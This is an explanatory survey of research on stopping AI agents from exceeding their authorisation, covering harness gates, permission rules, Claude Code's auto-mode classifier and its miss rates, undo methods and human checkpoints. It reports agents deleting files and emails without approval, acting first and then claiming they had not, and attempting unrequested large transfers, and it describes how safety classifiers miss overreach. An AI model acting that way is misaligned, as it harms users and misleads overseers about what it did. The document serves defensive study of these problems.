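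The last comparison does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways. The simulated user refused every proposal that went beyond the authorisation, but real users may be unavailable or approve one by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. This is too general, because they built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overreached, and ordinary work probably contains fewer of them. But they counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so they missed any others. The tasks had a five-minute limit, so the results may not apply to long runs.

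Explicitly stating what an agent is authorised to do can greatly reduce unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark, with 500 programming scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed such a statement, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. But Yue's experience suggests that a stated limit can stop working if it drops out of the context.

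None of these rates measures irreversible harm. Archiving an unimportant email without permission counts as an unauthorised action, but the user can restore it in seconds. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge gives one score for how far the agent exceeded its authorisation and another for the consequences, including whether anyone can reverse them.

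## What can software check before an action runs?

Summer Yue had told her agent to wait for her approval, but it began deleting her emails anyway. An instruction in the prompt is only part of the text the model reads, so it fails if the model gives it too little weight or the harness drops it from the context. A check in the harness works even if the model ignores its instructions. The model proposes a tool call, a separate program approves or rejects it, and a rejected call never reaches the tool.

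Claude Code supports both methods. A developer can write "do not delete backups" in the model's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, or set a deny rule that the harness enforces. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block matching calls in every mode, including the one that skips approval requests.

Developers cannot turn every instruction into a rule that software can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, and human labels suggest that the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it cannot inspect content, so it cannot enforce "never commit secrets".

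Other checks catch some of what these rules miss. The table lists the main ones, ordered roughly by the resources they require, with examples from the full-disk case.

| Measure | Main cost | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument gate | Milliseconds of computing | A delete command with an option that does not exist | A valid command to delete the wrong folder |
| Permission gate | Deciding what each task needs | Any deletion, if the task allows only moving files | Deleting the archive, if the task allows deletion |
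| Preview | A trial run or simulation | A file pattern that also matches the live database | The fact that the archive is the only copy |
| Separate judge | One or more model calls | Emptying a colleague's folder, which the administrator never mentioned | A false belief that the judge shares with the agent |
| Saved state | Storage and a tested way to restore it | A wrong deletion that someone notices in time | A wrong deletion that nobody notices until the copy has expired |

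### Gates on arguments

A gate is a fixed check in code that an action or answer must pass. It always gives the same result for the same input, but it can only detect the errors its programmer described.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a gate for shell commands. The gate checks that the command's syntax is valid, that the program exists on the computer, and that the program's help text lists every option used. The test set had 1,986 valid commands and four times as many invalid ones. The gate caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds per command.

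All the false alarms came from the check on options, because help texts are often incomplete or hard to parse. The other two checks made no mistakes. They caught half of the invalid commands because the test was designed so that exactly half had bad syntax or named a missing program.

False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most commands are valid. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 commands are invalid, about the same share as in the SWE-agent runs that Shan and colleagues studied. At Althoubi's rates, the full gate would catch about 77 of them and wrongly flag 92 valid commands. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only if it fails one of the two exact checks, and warning the agent about doubtful options. A refined version of the check reduces these warnings to 7.0% of valid commands.

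The format of an action also affects whether a gate can check it. Some coding agents identify the text to replace by its line number, and others quote the old text. Althoubi tested both on 640 edits to Python files. When the lines had shifted by one, edits by line number changed the wrong text without any error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that had to match the quoted text exactly never did this, because the program stopped if it could not find the text.

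Stricter matching also rejects more good edits. Althoubi's own editing program made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed 51% of single edits to files that had since changed, compared with 98% for a more lenient method. The agent has to retry when an edit is refused, but a silent mistake may remain in the file.

Gates can also compare a call with the current state of the computer. StateMirror, which Shan and colleagues built, works out what must be true for a call to work and checks it before the call runs. In one case, an agent entered the number 100 where a search tool takes a file name. StateMirror found no file named "100" and identified the call as invalid. It can also detect a command to run a test that does not exist.

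Like a schema validator, these programs cannot detect when a valid action is the wrong one. Althoubi also created the errors artificially, and all 51 commands and edits from a real model were valid. The results therefore show how well the gate detects certain kinds of error, but not how much it would improve an agent's work.

### Gates on permissions

A permission gate limits which tools an agent can use and where. If the disk agent had been allowed to list and move files but not delete them, it could not have destroyed the archive, regardless of its reasoning about the nightly backups.

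It is hard to decide in advance which permissions a task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that read a task and grant only the permissions the task seems to need. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but granted more risky permissions that the task did not require. An agent without a necessary permission has to stop or ask for it, so a strict gate creates extra work for people.

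### Previews

A preview shows what an action would do before it takes effect. For a deletion, the harness can list every matching file with its real location, and a program can reject the command if any file is outside the intended folder. No such check ran when an agent's script followed links and deleted 48,000 files from a working project.

When a tool has no preview function, an agent can test its calls in a simulation instead. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulated environment that checks an agent's tool calls, returns invented but plausible responses and tracks the effects of each call. Revising calls there before using the real tools raised the scores of several models on tool-use benchmarks. But a simulated disk would contain the dangerous links only if someone had copied them into the simulation.

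Even an accurate preview shows only the immediate effect of a command. A list of the files in the archive would not show that no other copy exists, unless the preview also compared those files with the nightly backups. The preview can also go out of date if someone changes the folder before the command runs.

### A separate judge

Some questions depend on what an instruction means, such as whether "clean up the project" includes deleting an old branch of the code. A judge can consider these questions because it is a language model, but it requires at least one extra model call and can be wrong.

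*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether judges follow a stated authorisation. On 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct verdict 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Other models did much worse on a separate set of 160 requests. One of them, a harmful-content detector, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, probably because an unauthorised action often looks harmless in itself.

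These tests had written policies and known correct answers. Users rarely specify exactly what an agent may do, so a judge in everyday use also has to infer what they meant.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every shell command and file edit by default. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier has to review:

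1. The harness immediately runs tools that only read or search, along with actions that the user's own rules allow. It ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. It also runs edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

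The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "the user already approved this" might lead the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier became worse at detecting overreach.

However, the classifier cannot check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

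The classifier reviews an action in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than 20 default rules, such as those against causing irreversible loss or changing shared resources that the agent did not create. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised this particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

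When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the run.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
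| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorisation | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through some actions that the first stage would have blocked. If false alarms occur independently, a run of 100 calls has about a 33% chance of at least one, after which the agent usually just has to try again. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

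In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

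An independent test found a much higher miss rate. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers gave Claude Code 128 tasks that varied in how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%).

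Some of these misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. Of the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3%. Both results can be accurate, because the researchers designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic collected its cases from employees' sessions. A team whose requests are often vague should not expect a miss rate as low as 17%.

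Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and made auto mode the default on several plans after comparing it with human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier now receives the state of a project before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. It also describes how auto mode blocked an agent's command to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, which would have ended other people's training jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

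### VReAct: a check for each level of a task

Auto mode reviews single actions, but an agent can also fail because its plan is wrong or because results that are each correct do not fit together. In September 2026, Afoud and Wu proposed VReAct to check for these problems as well. They adapted the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing.

The table shows the three levels with their example of a program that loses the time zone from its timestamps.

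| Level | What it specifies | Matching check | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What would satisfy the request | Acceptance check on the final answer | The test that showed the problem now passes |
| Plan | The subtasks and how their results fit together | Integration check on the combined results | The project's other tests still pass |
| Step | One tool, one argument and the expected type of result | Unit check on one result | The edit applies, the file is readable and its own tests pass |

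A controller, which is an ordinary program as in EoG, runs the process:

1. It gives the model one step to carry out.
2. It passes the result through that level's gates. If the gates accept it and the question depends on meaning, it also asks a judge.
3. If a check rejects the result, the controller sends the work back to the matching level. A failed unit check repeats one step, while a failed integration check changes the plan and discards only the work that depended on the faulty part.
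4. Each level has a fixed number of retries. When they run out, the agent refuses to answer and reports which level failed.

Suppose two edits each pass their own tests but together break three older tests. The mistake is in the plan, so the controller returns to the planning level instead of repeating either edit. If one edit fails its check three times, the run ends with a message such as "failed at the unit check, edit 2, patch does not apply". Another program can act on that message more easily than on a long record of failed attempts.

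Afoud and Wu require that every check be separate from the component that did the work and that the agent be unable to overrule the verdict. They also distinguish gates from guards, which limit the loop without judging whether the work is correct. A ban on identical calls, for example, is a guard.

In this design, the controller would also store accepted results in one list and short reasons for rejections in another, and give the model only the entries it needs for its current subtask. This might reduce self-conditioning, since failed attempts would no longer fill the context. Afoud and Wu have not yet built this memory or the integration check.

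### The VReAct pilot

Afoud and Wu tested the other parts with five questions that each required four connected facts. The agent had to find these facts among 20 paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. Every version used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Most versions ran twice on each question, for 47 runs in total.

| Version | Runs | Correct | Refused or gave no answer | Stopped by the model's provider |
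|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards and gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Guards, gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Guards, gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unverified versions attempted five questions each under a limit of 12 steps, and they reached the limit every time without answering. When Afoud and Wu removed the limit, the agents kept calling the same tool until the provider refused further requests. The verified version without a planner answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two.

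The checks led to nine corrections, eight from gates and one from a judge. A correction means that the agent changed its answer after a rejection and the check accepted the new one, though the new answer could still be wrong. The judge's one useful catch was an answer that was just a placeholder. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate for that error, and they suggest using judges during development to find missing gates.

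Following a plan lowered the agents' success rate from 12 of 15 runs to one of 12. Dividing 12 steps among four subtasks left only three for each, and one wrong result spoiled the subtasks after it. An integration check might have caught some of these errors. The judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they did not guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do.

The pilot provides very little evidence about verification in general. The second round of the best version repeated the first exactly, so its eight successes in ten runs amount to four successes on five different questions. With five questions, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Afoud and Wu report that the version with gates and a planner also repeated itself exactly, but that cannot be right if it succeeded once in ten runs, because two identical rounds would give an even number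 of successes.

The gates may not have caused the improvement, because the verified versions also had guards, including one that blocked repeated identical calls. That guard alone could have stopped the loops that trapped the plain agents, and the pilot did not test guards and gates separately.

The model was also too weak to show the problem the researchers most wanted to study, which was confident wrong answers. None of the 47 runs produced one, so the pilot could not test whether the checks would catch it. In informal trials with larger models, the plain agents finished but sometimes gave fluent answers that their evidence did not support. The gates accepted those answers and the judge rejected them, so judges may matter more for today's much stronger models than the pilot suggests. The pilot's best-supported result is the modest finding that a controller with fixed limits can make an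 agent stop and report where it failed.

### Undo by snapshot

If a check approves a harmful action, the remaining protection is the ability to reverse it. The harness can restore the system's earlier state from a saved copy, called a snapshot, but it must make the snapshot before the action runs.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, explain why the earlier state is necessary. Suppose an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new settings contain only the 60, so nobody can calculate the old value from them. If $s$ is the state before a change $m$, and $w(s)$ is what the program saved beforehand, an undo program $u$ has to satisfy

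$$u(m(s), w(s)) \simeq s$$

where $\simeq$ means that the two states are equivalent in every respect that matters. The saved information must also include whether the setting existed at all. If it did not, the undo program has to delete it.

Sah and colleagues asked a model to write changes to an agent's own tools and settings, along with a program to undo each change. They then tested the undo programs from many starting states. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) had an undo program that failed. Asking the model to repair these programs fixed none of them at first, mainly because the available commands could not restore things such as files or the order of components. A developer should therefore test an undo function from more than one starting state.

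Frequent snapshots can add little to an agent's running time. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system administration tasks, it added 1% to the running time, while full snapshots added 20%. The overhead would probably be higher for tasks that change many large files.

The harness should restore the agent's context as well as the files. Otherwise, the model may continue as though its earlier changes were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the files and context to the same point and keeps a short record of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

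Snapshots fail in two common situations. If nobody notices the error, nothing triggers the restoration, so Althoubi recommends also checking actions before they run. And a snapshot covers only the systems the harness controls, so restoring it cannot undo a sent email or a payment. Few researchers have worked on this second problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that only 27 offer any form of rollback, and most of those do not reverse effects on the outside world.

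### Undo by compensating action

When an agent cannot restore the earlier state, it may still be able to compensate for the action. Database researchers described this method in 1987 under the name "saga". Each action $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$, such as a cancellation for a booking. If action $T_j$ fails, the system compensates for the completed actions in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

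The reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to language-model agents. Its main example is a five-booking trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The table adds invented prices and the assumption that the agent pays for each booking immediately.

| Step | Booking | Payment | Compensating action | Money lost |
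|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | $900 | Cancel for a fee | $200 |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | $600 | Cancel free of charge | $0 |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | $80 | Cancel without a refund | $80 |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | $300 | Cancel and pay for one night | $150 |
| 5 | Flight home | None, because the flight is full | None needed | $0 |

When step 5 fails, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. The user has paid $1,880 and gets $1,450 back. Every cancellation works as intended, but the user loses $430 and has no trip.

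Confirming that the flight home was available before paying for the train would have reduced the loss, because the agent could have stopped earlier. The agent also might not need to cancel everything. SagaLLM records which bookings depend on each other, so the agent can look for a flight on the next day and change only the affected bookings.

The compensating actions can also fail, for instance if the hotel's cancellation deadline passes while the agent is still trying to book the flight. The method also needs a signal that something went wrong. If the agent books the right hotel for the wrong week, the payment succeeds and no compensation starts. When several agents work at once, reversing one agent's action may require changes to what the others have done since, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes.

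Chang and Geng's experiments show why a program should record completed actions outside the model. In one scheduling puzzle, a driver had reached the airport by 12:40. When DeepSeek R1 revised the plan after a traffic alert at 1:00, it scheduled the driver to leave for the airport at 1:05. A system that has the wrong record of its bookings in the same way cannot cancel the right ones. The experiments do not show how often compensation works in practice, because they used models from early 2025 and four puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, with no real bookings to cancel.

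The paper states that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but the schedule it prints for OpenAI's o1 also gets everyone to the wedding on time. SagaLLM's advantage over a stronger model may therefore be smaller than the paper suggests.

### POLAR: finding the undo first

SagaLLM reverses actions after a failure. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead look for a way to reverse an action before it runs, and block the action if they find none. A person first writes a catalogue of how to undo each tool's effects. POLAR combines it with the current state of the database and gives each undo step $u$ a score:

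| Type of recovery | Score $\phi(u)$ |
|---|---|
| An exact reversal exists | $w$, the catalogue author's confidence in the entry |
| An exact reversal exists under a certain condition | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A further action compensates at a loss | $w(1 - \text{loss})$ |
| The action is irreversible or affects outsiders | 0 |

The score for a sequence of undo steps $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

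$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. If the catalogue's author is 95% confident that a user can cancel a flight and sets the loss at 10%, the score is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, and the booking can go ahead. A non-refundable train ticket scores zero, so POLAR would block the purchase even if the user had asked for that specific ticket.

The experiments showed the same weakness. Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempts for each of the 18 combinations of model and business. POLAR raised the average task score in eight combinations. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the two strongest. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method also helped the four weaker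 models and hurt the two strongest on those tasks.

In the shop, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked its attempts to return delivered orders 150 times, because the catalogue classified a return as affecting outsiders. The customer may have wanted many of those returns.

POLAR's gains may not come from its search for a way to undo changes. In a separate test on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed so many catalogue entries that POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. For a weak agent that often makes wrong changes, blocking nearly all changes may be as useful as blocking them selectively.

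POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the study does not show that they would have worked. No one labeled which blocked actions were harmful, either. A customer's return is hard to reverse but can still be the right action, so a program that checks only reversibility cannot determine whether to allow it.

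## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

At a human checkpoint, an agent must pause until a person approves, changes or rejects what it proposes. For example, when POLAR blocked a customer's return because the return would be hard to reverse, a person could have settled the matter by answering one question. But each pause takes someone's time, so developers have to decide which actions justify one.

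### Five triggers

| Trigger | Example with the full disk | What can detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | The agent is about to delete the archive permanently | A program with a list of labelled tools | Stops correct actions as well as wrong ones |
| Size of the possible loss | The archive holds customer records | A program with rules about data and amounts | Often nobody has recorded what the data is worth |
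| Uncertainty | The model gives a 60% chance that the nightly backups cover the archive | The model, or a classifier trained on its past errors | Misses confident mistakes |
| Ambiguity in the request | "Old backups" might or might not include the archive | The model, or a search that counts the matches | The model may not notice the other meaning |
| Departure from an approved plan | The plan mentioned only nightly backups | A program, if the plan names tools and targets | No help if the plan is wrong |

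*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits the corrections possible later in the run. This is a reason for the agent to ask before the first irreversible action that depends on a doubtful assumption. In the disk example, that point came just before step 4.

Neither the chance of error nor the type of action is a good guide on its own. A web search and a bank transfer may both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the agent can easily repeat the search. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *Safety Sentry* that asking about every action of a certain type produces routine interruptions, so people learn to approve even the most important alerts without checking them. Their guard model instead decides whether to execute, ask about or refuse each proposed action.

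### When asking is worth the cost

A simple rule combines most of these triggers. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and $a$ the cost of asking. If the agent acts at once, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the reviewer misses a share $1-c$ of the errors, and the expected cost is $(1-c)pL + a$. Asking is cheaper when

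$$c \times p \times L > a$$

Uncertainty and ambiguity raise $p$. Departing from the plan also raises $p$ if the person who approved the plan had good reasons. An irreversible action raises $L$ because nobody can reduce the loss afterwards.

| Action | $c$ | $p$ | $L$ | Expected saving, $cpL$ | Cost of asking, $a$ | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | 0.9 | 0.02 | $5,000 | $90 | $2 | Yes |
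| Read a list of files | 0.9 | 0.02 | $1 | 2 cents | $2 | No |

These figures are invented, but they show that rough estimates are often enough. Asking about the deletion would be worthwhile unless the estimate of the expected saving were at least 45 times too high. With the same $c$, $p$ and $a$, asking becomes worthwhile when the potential loss exceeds about $111, so precise estimates matter mainly for actions near that level.

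The downside of asking is the easiest input to estimate, since it is mostly a few minutes of someone's time and a delay to the agent's work. Frequent questions may also cause approval fatigue, which lowers $c$ for later questions. The rule omits this effect because it treats each question separately.

The loss depends on facts that perhaps nobody has checked, such as whether a backup exists. The chance of error is even harder to estimate. A developer can calculate an average error rate from past runs, but it may be far too low for an unusual request, and agents overestimate their own chances of success. Few organisations know what share of errors their reviewers catch, and that share probably varies with the task and what the reviewer sees.

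Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If they refuse a share $f$ of these, at a cost of $G$ each, asking is worthwhile only when

$$cpL > a + (1-p)fG$$

A low expected loss can also include a small chance of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1, so the rule would not justify spending $2 to ask a person, even for a small company that could not survive the loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that act on stored memories, adds a limit on the chance of a large loss. Its agent proceeds only if the action meets that limit and the expected loss is below both a fixed ceiling and the loss from not acting.

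### Choosing between a person and a cheaper check

The rule compares asking a person with acting at once, but there are other options, such as an automatic check. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $4. Asking a person who catches 90% of errors, at a cost of $2, reduces the total expected cost to $2.40. An automatic check that costs one cent and catches 58% of errors reduces it to $1.69. The automatic check is therefore the best option here, although asking would still be better than acting at once.

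*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that makes this comparison before every tool call. It estimates the chance of failure and the severity of the consequences, then picks the option with the lowest total of remaining risk, computation and demands on people. The available options depend on whether the action is reversible. The program can run a reversible change in a sandbox first, or send a serious irreversible action to a person.

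The simulation used to test CASEL had 20 rounds of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions in each run. About 58% of the actions only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Except for the version with no checks, all the methods in the table could use the same kinds of check and used the same amount of computing.

| How the program chose actions to check | Runs with a serious harmful error (%) | Average harm per run | Runs with no errors (%) | Actions sent to a person (%) |
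|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8 | 0.428 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Highest chance of error | 14.8 | 0.184 | 48.8 | 6.9 |
| Most severe consequences | 4.4 | 0.136 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| Chance of error × severity | 5.8 | 0.120 | 46.3 | 12.6 |
| CASEL | 7.0 | 0.123 | 47.0 | 8.7 |

Ranking actions by uncertainty alone gave the most error-free runs of any method, but about twice as many runs with serious harm as CASEL. Multiplying the chance of error by its severity worked about as well as CASEL, whose main advantage was saving people time by sending them about 30% fewer actions. When the researchers limited CASEL to automatic verification, serious harm rose to 15.5% of runs, so most of its benefit came from using sandboxes and human approval where they suited the action.

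Giving each run a fixed risk budget made the results worse. Once the agent had used up its budget, the program began checking low-risk actions late in the run, and serious harm occurred in 11.8% of runs.

The researchers assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, so the simulation does not measure how well approval works. Halving the effectiveness of all the checks raised serious harm from 7.0% to 21.0% of runs. Halving the program's estimates of the chance of error raised it to 16.6%, and halving its estimates of severity raised it to 18.8%. CASEL still did better than ranking by uncertainty under the same conditions, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates.

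### When the request is ambiguous

A clarifying question can resolve an ambiguity that a request for approval leaves in place. Someone who has forgotten that folder B exists might answer yes to "May I delete folder A?", but "Do you mean folder A or folder B?" would show them the choice. In another simulation, where one action in ten lacked part of the user's intention, Zhang and colleagues assumed that approval would remove half of the resulting errors and a clarifying question would remove 95%. Adding clarifying questions cut the share of runs with serious harm from 18.5% to 8.4% with the same amount of computing.

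Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding when such a question is worthwhile. Let $b$ be the agent's present beliefs about what the user wants and $V(b)$ the expected value of its best available action. A question $q$ may receive different answers $y$, each of which would change those beliefs to $b_y$. The net value of the question is

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - a$$

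where $a$ is again the cost of asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts if none is above zero.

Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the user means folder A and a 30% chance that the user means folder B. Deleting the right folder is worth $10, deleting the wrong one costs $100, doing nothing is worth $0, and asking the user costs $2. Deleting folder A without asking has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 = -\$23$, so without an answer the agent should do nothing. If the agent asks and gets a reliable answer, it can delete the right folder and gain $8 after the cost of asking. Asking has no value if every answer would lead to the same action.

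This calculation explains why a fixed confidence threshold works badly across tasks. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% applies the same standard to a guessing game and a medical diagnosis. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the model's estimates of what the user wants. It also assumes every question bothers the user equally, although a tenth question is probably more annoying than the first.

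### Do agents stop without being forced to?

An agent could apply these rules itself and ask for help when needed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while a small change in the other gives it a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, a conflict between records or a failed tool. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero.

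The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Contradictory instructions and missing or conflicting information were harder for models than inadequate tools.

The models were hardly more cautious when an action would change something. They refused or asked in 63.0% of these cases, compared with 62.0% when the task was only to report information. In 74% of the failures that depended on something discovered during the run, the agent had received the warning sign in a tool result and continued anyway.

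Some agents acted first and raised the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then reported that it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the payment.

The newest models in this test date from spring 2026, and later ones may do better. But the results are a good reason for the harness to enforce checkpoints on serious actions instead of relying on the model to ask.

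### What the agent must establish before it acts

The cost rule needs a probability of error, which an agent may have no way to estimate. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard that does not require one. It concerns the assumptions behind a request. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits that name. An agent may act if each such assumption meets at least one of three conditions:

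- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the assumption is true, as when a complete search returns one reservation.
- **Answered:** the agent has raised the question, and the user has decided it or explicitly authorised the action.
- **Disclosed:** the agent tells the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

Zhao and colleagues define the first condition in terms of sets. Let $E$ be the set of possible situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and $H$ the set in which the assumption is true. The assumption is settled if every situation in $E$ is also in $H$:

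$$E \subseteq H$$

If the two sets don't overlap, the evidence refutes the assumption, as when a search finds two matching reservations. Otherwise, the question is still open.

The disk agent assumed that the nightly backups covered the archive. It could have checked by comparing the files or asking the administrator. It could also have moved the archive to slower storage, which is reversible, and reported that it had not confirmed the backups.

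Zhao and colleagues tested how agents behave when two records fit a request. They wrote 16 tasks, each with a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action. They varied only what the search revealed about the second record. The 36 earlier agents came from many developers, and the newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted in most runs | Runs in which earlier agents acted (%) | Runs in which the newest models acted (%) |
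|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 33 of 36 | 80 | 96–100 |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 32 of 36 | 79 | 93–100 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 29 of 35 | 79 | 3–14 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 32 of 36 | 84 | 38–81 |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 6 of 36 | 20 | 0 |

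Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked separately, but most of those that could still acted in at least a quarter of the runs that included it. Agents that opened the second record rarely acted, while those that did not open it acted about three quarters of the time. The newest models always opened the second record when the search had counted it, and then never acted, but they nearly always acted when nothing signalled that it existed.

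No amount of caution can solve that last problem selectively. If every lookup available to the agent gives the same results whether one record or two exist, then

$$P(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{one record}) = P(\text{acts before asking} \mid \text{two records})$$

Telling an agent to be careful can lower both probabilities, but only by making it ask more often when nothing is wrong. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by adding a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search gave no sign of a second record, each agent's rate of acting differed by at most nine percentage points between the two situations.

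The user's claims also affect whether agents act. In some related tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder that the search showed contained one item. Agents acted in 67% of runs when the user made no claim about the folder, but in only 28% when the user said it was empty, apparently because they compared the claim with the record. But when the search found two reservations, a user's statement that there was only one raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%. These averages cover the earlier agents that reliably acted when there was no problem, 27 in the folder tasks and 18 in the reservation tasks.

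Making an action reversible did not ensure that agents kept the user informed. When 13 earlier agents had a tool to restore a deleted record, those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

### Two customers with the same name

To measure the harm, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to 87 tasks in a retail benchmark. The second customer had the same name and postcode as the person making the request. The benchmark's original lookup returns only the first match, so the result depends on which customer comes first in the database.

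When the lookup returned the other customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without raising any doubt. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The table compares earlier agents' results with four lookups when the simulated user could give a street address. The first three averages cover both orders of the customers.

| Lookup | Wrong account changed (%) | Other customer's data revealed (%) | Task completed (%) |
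|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
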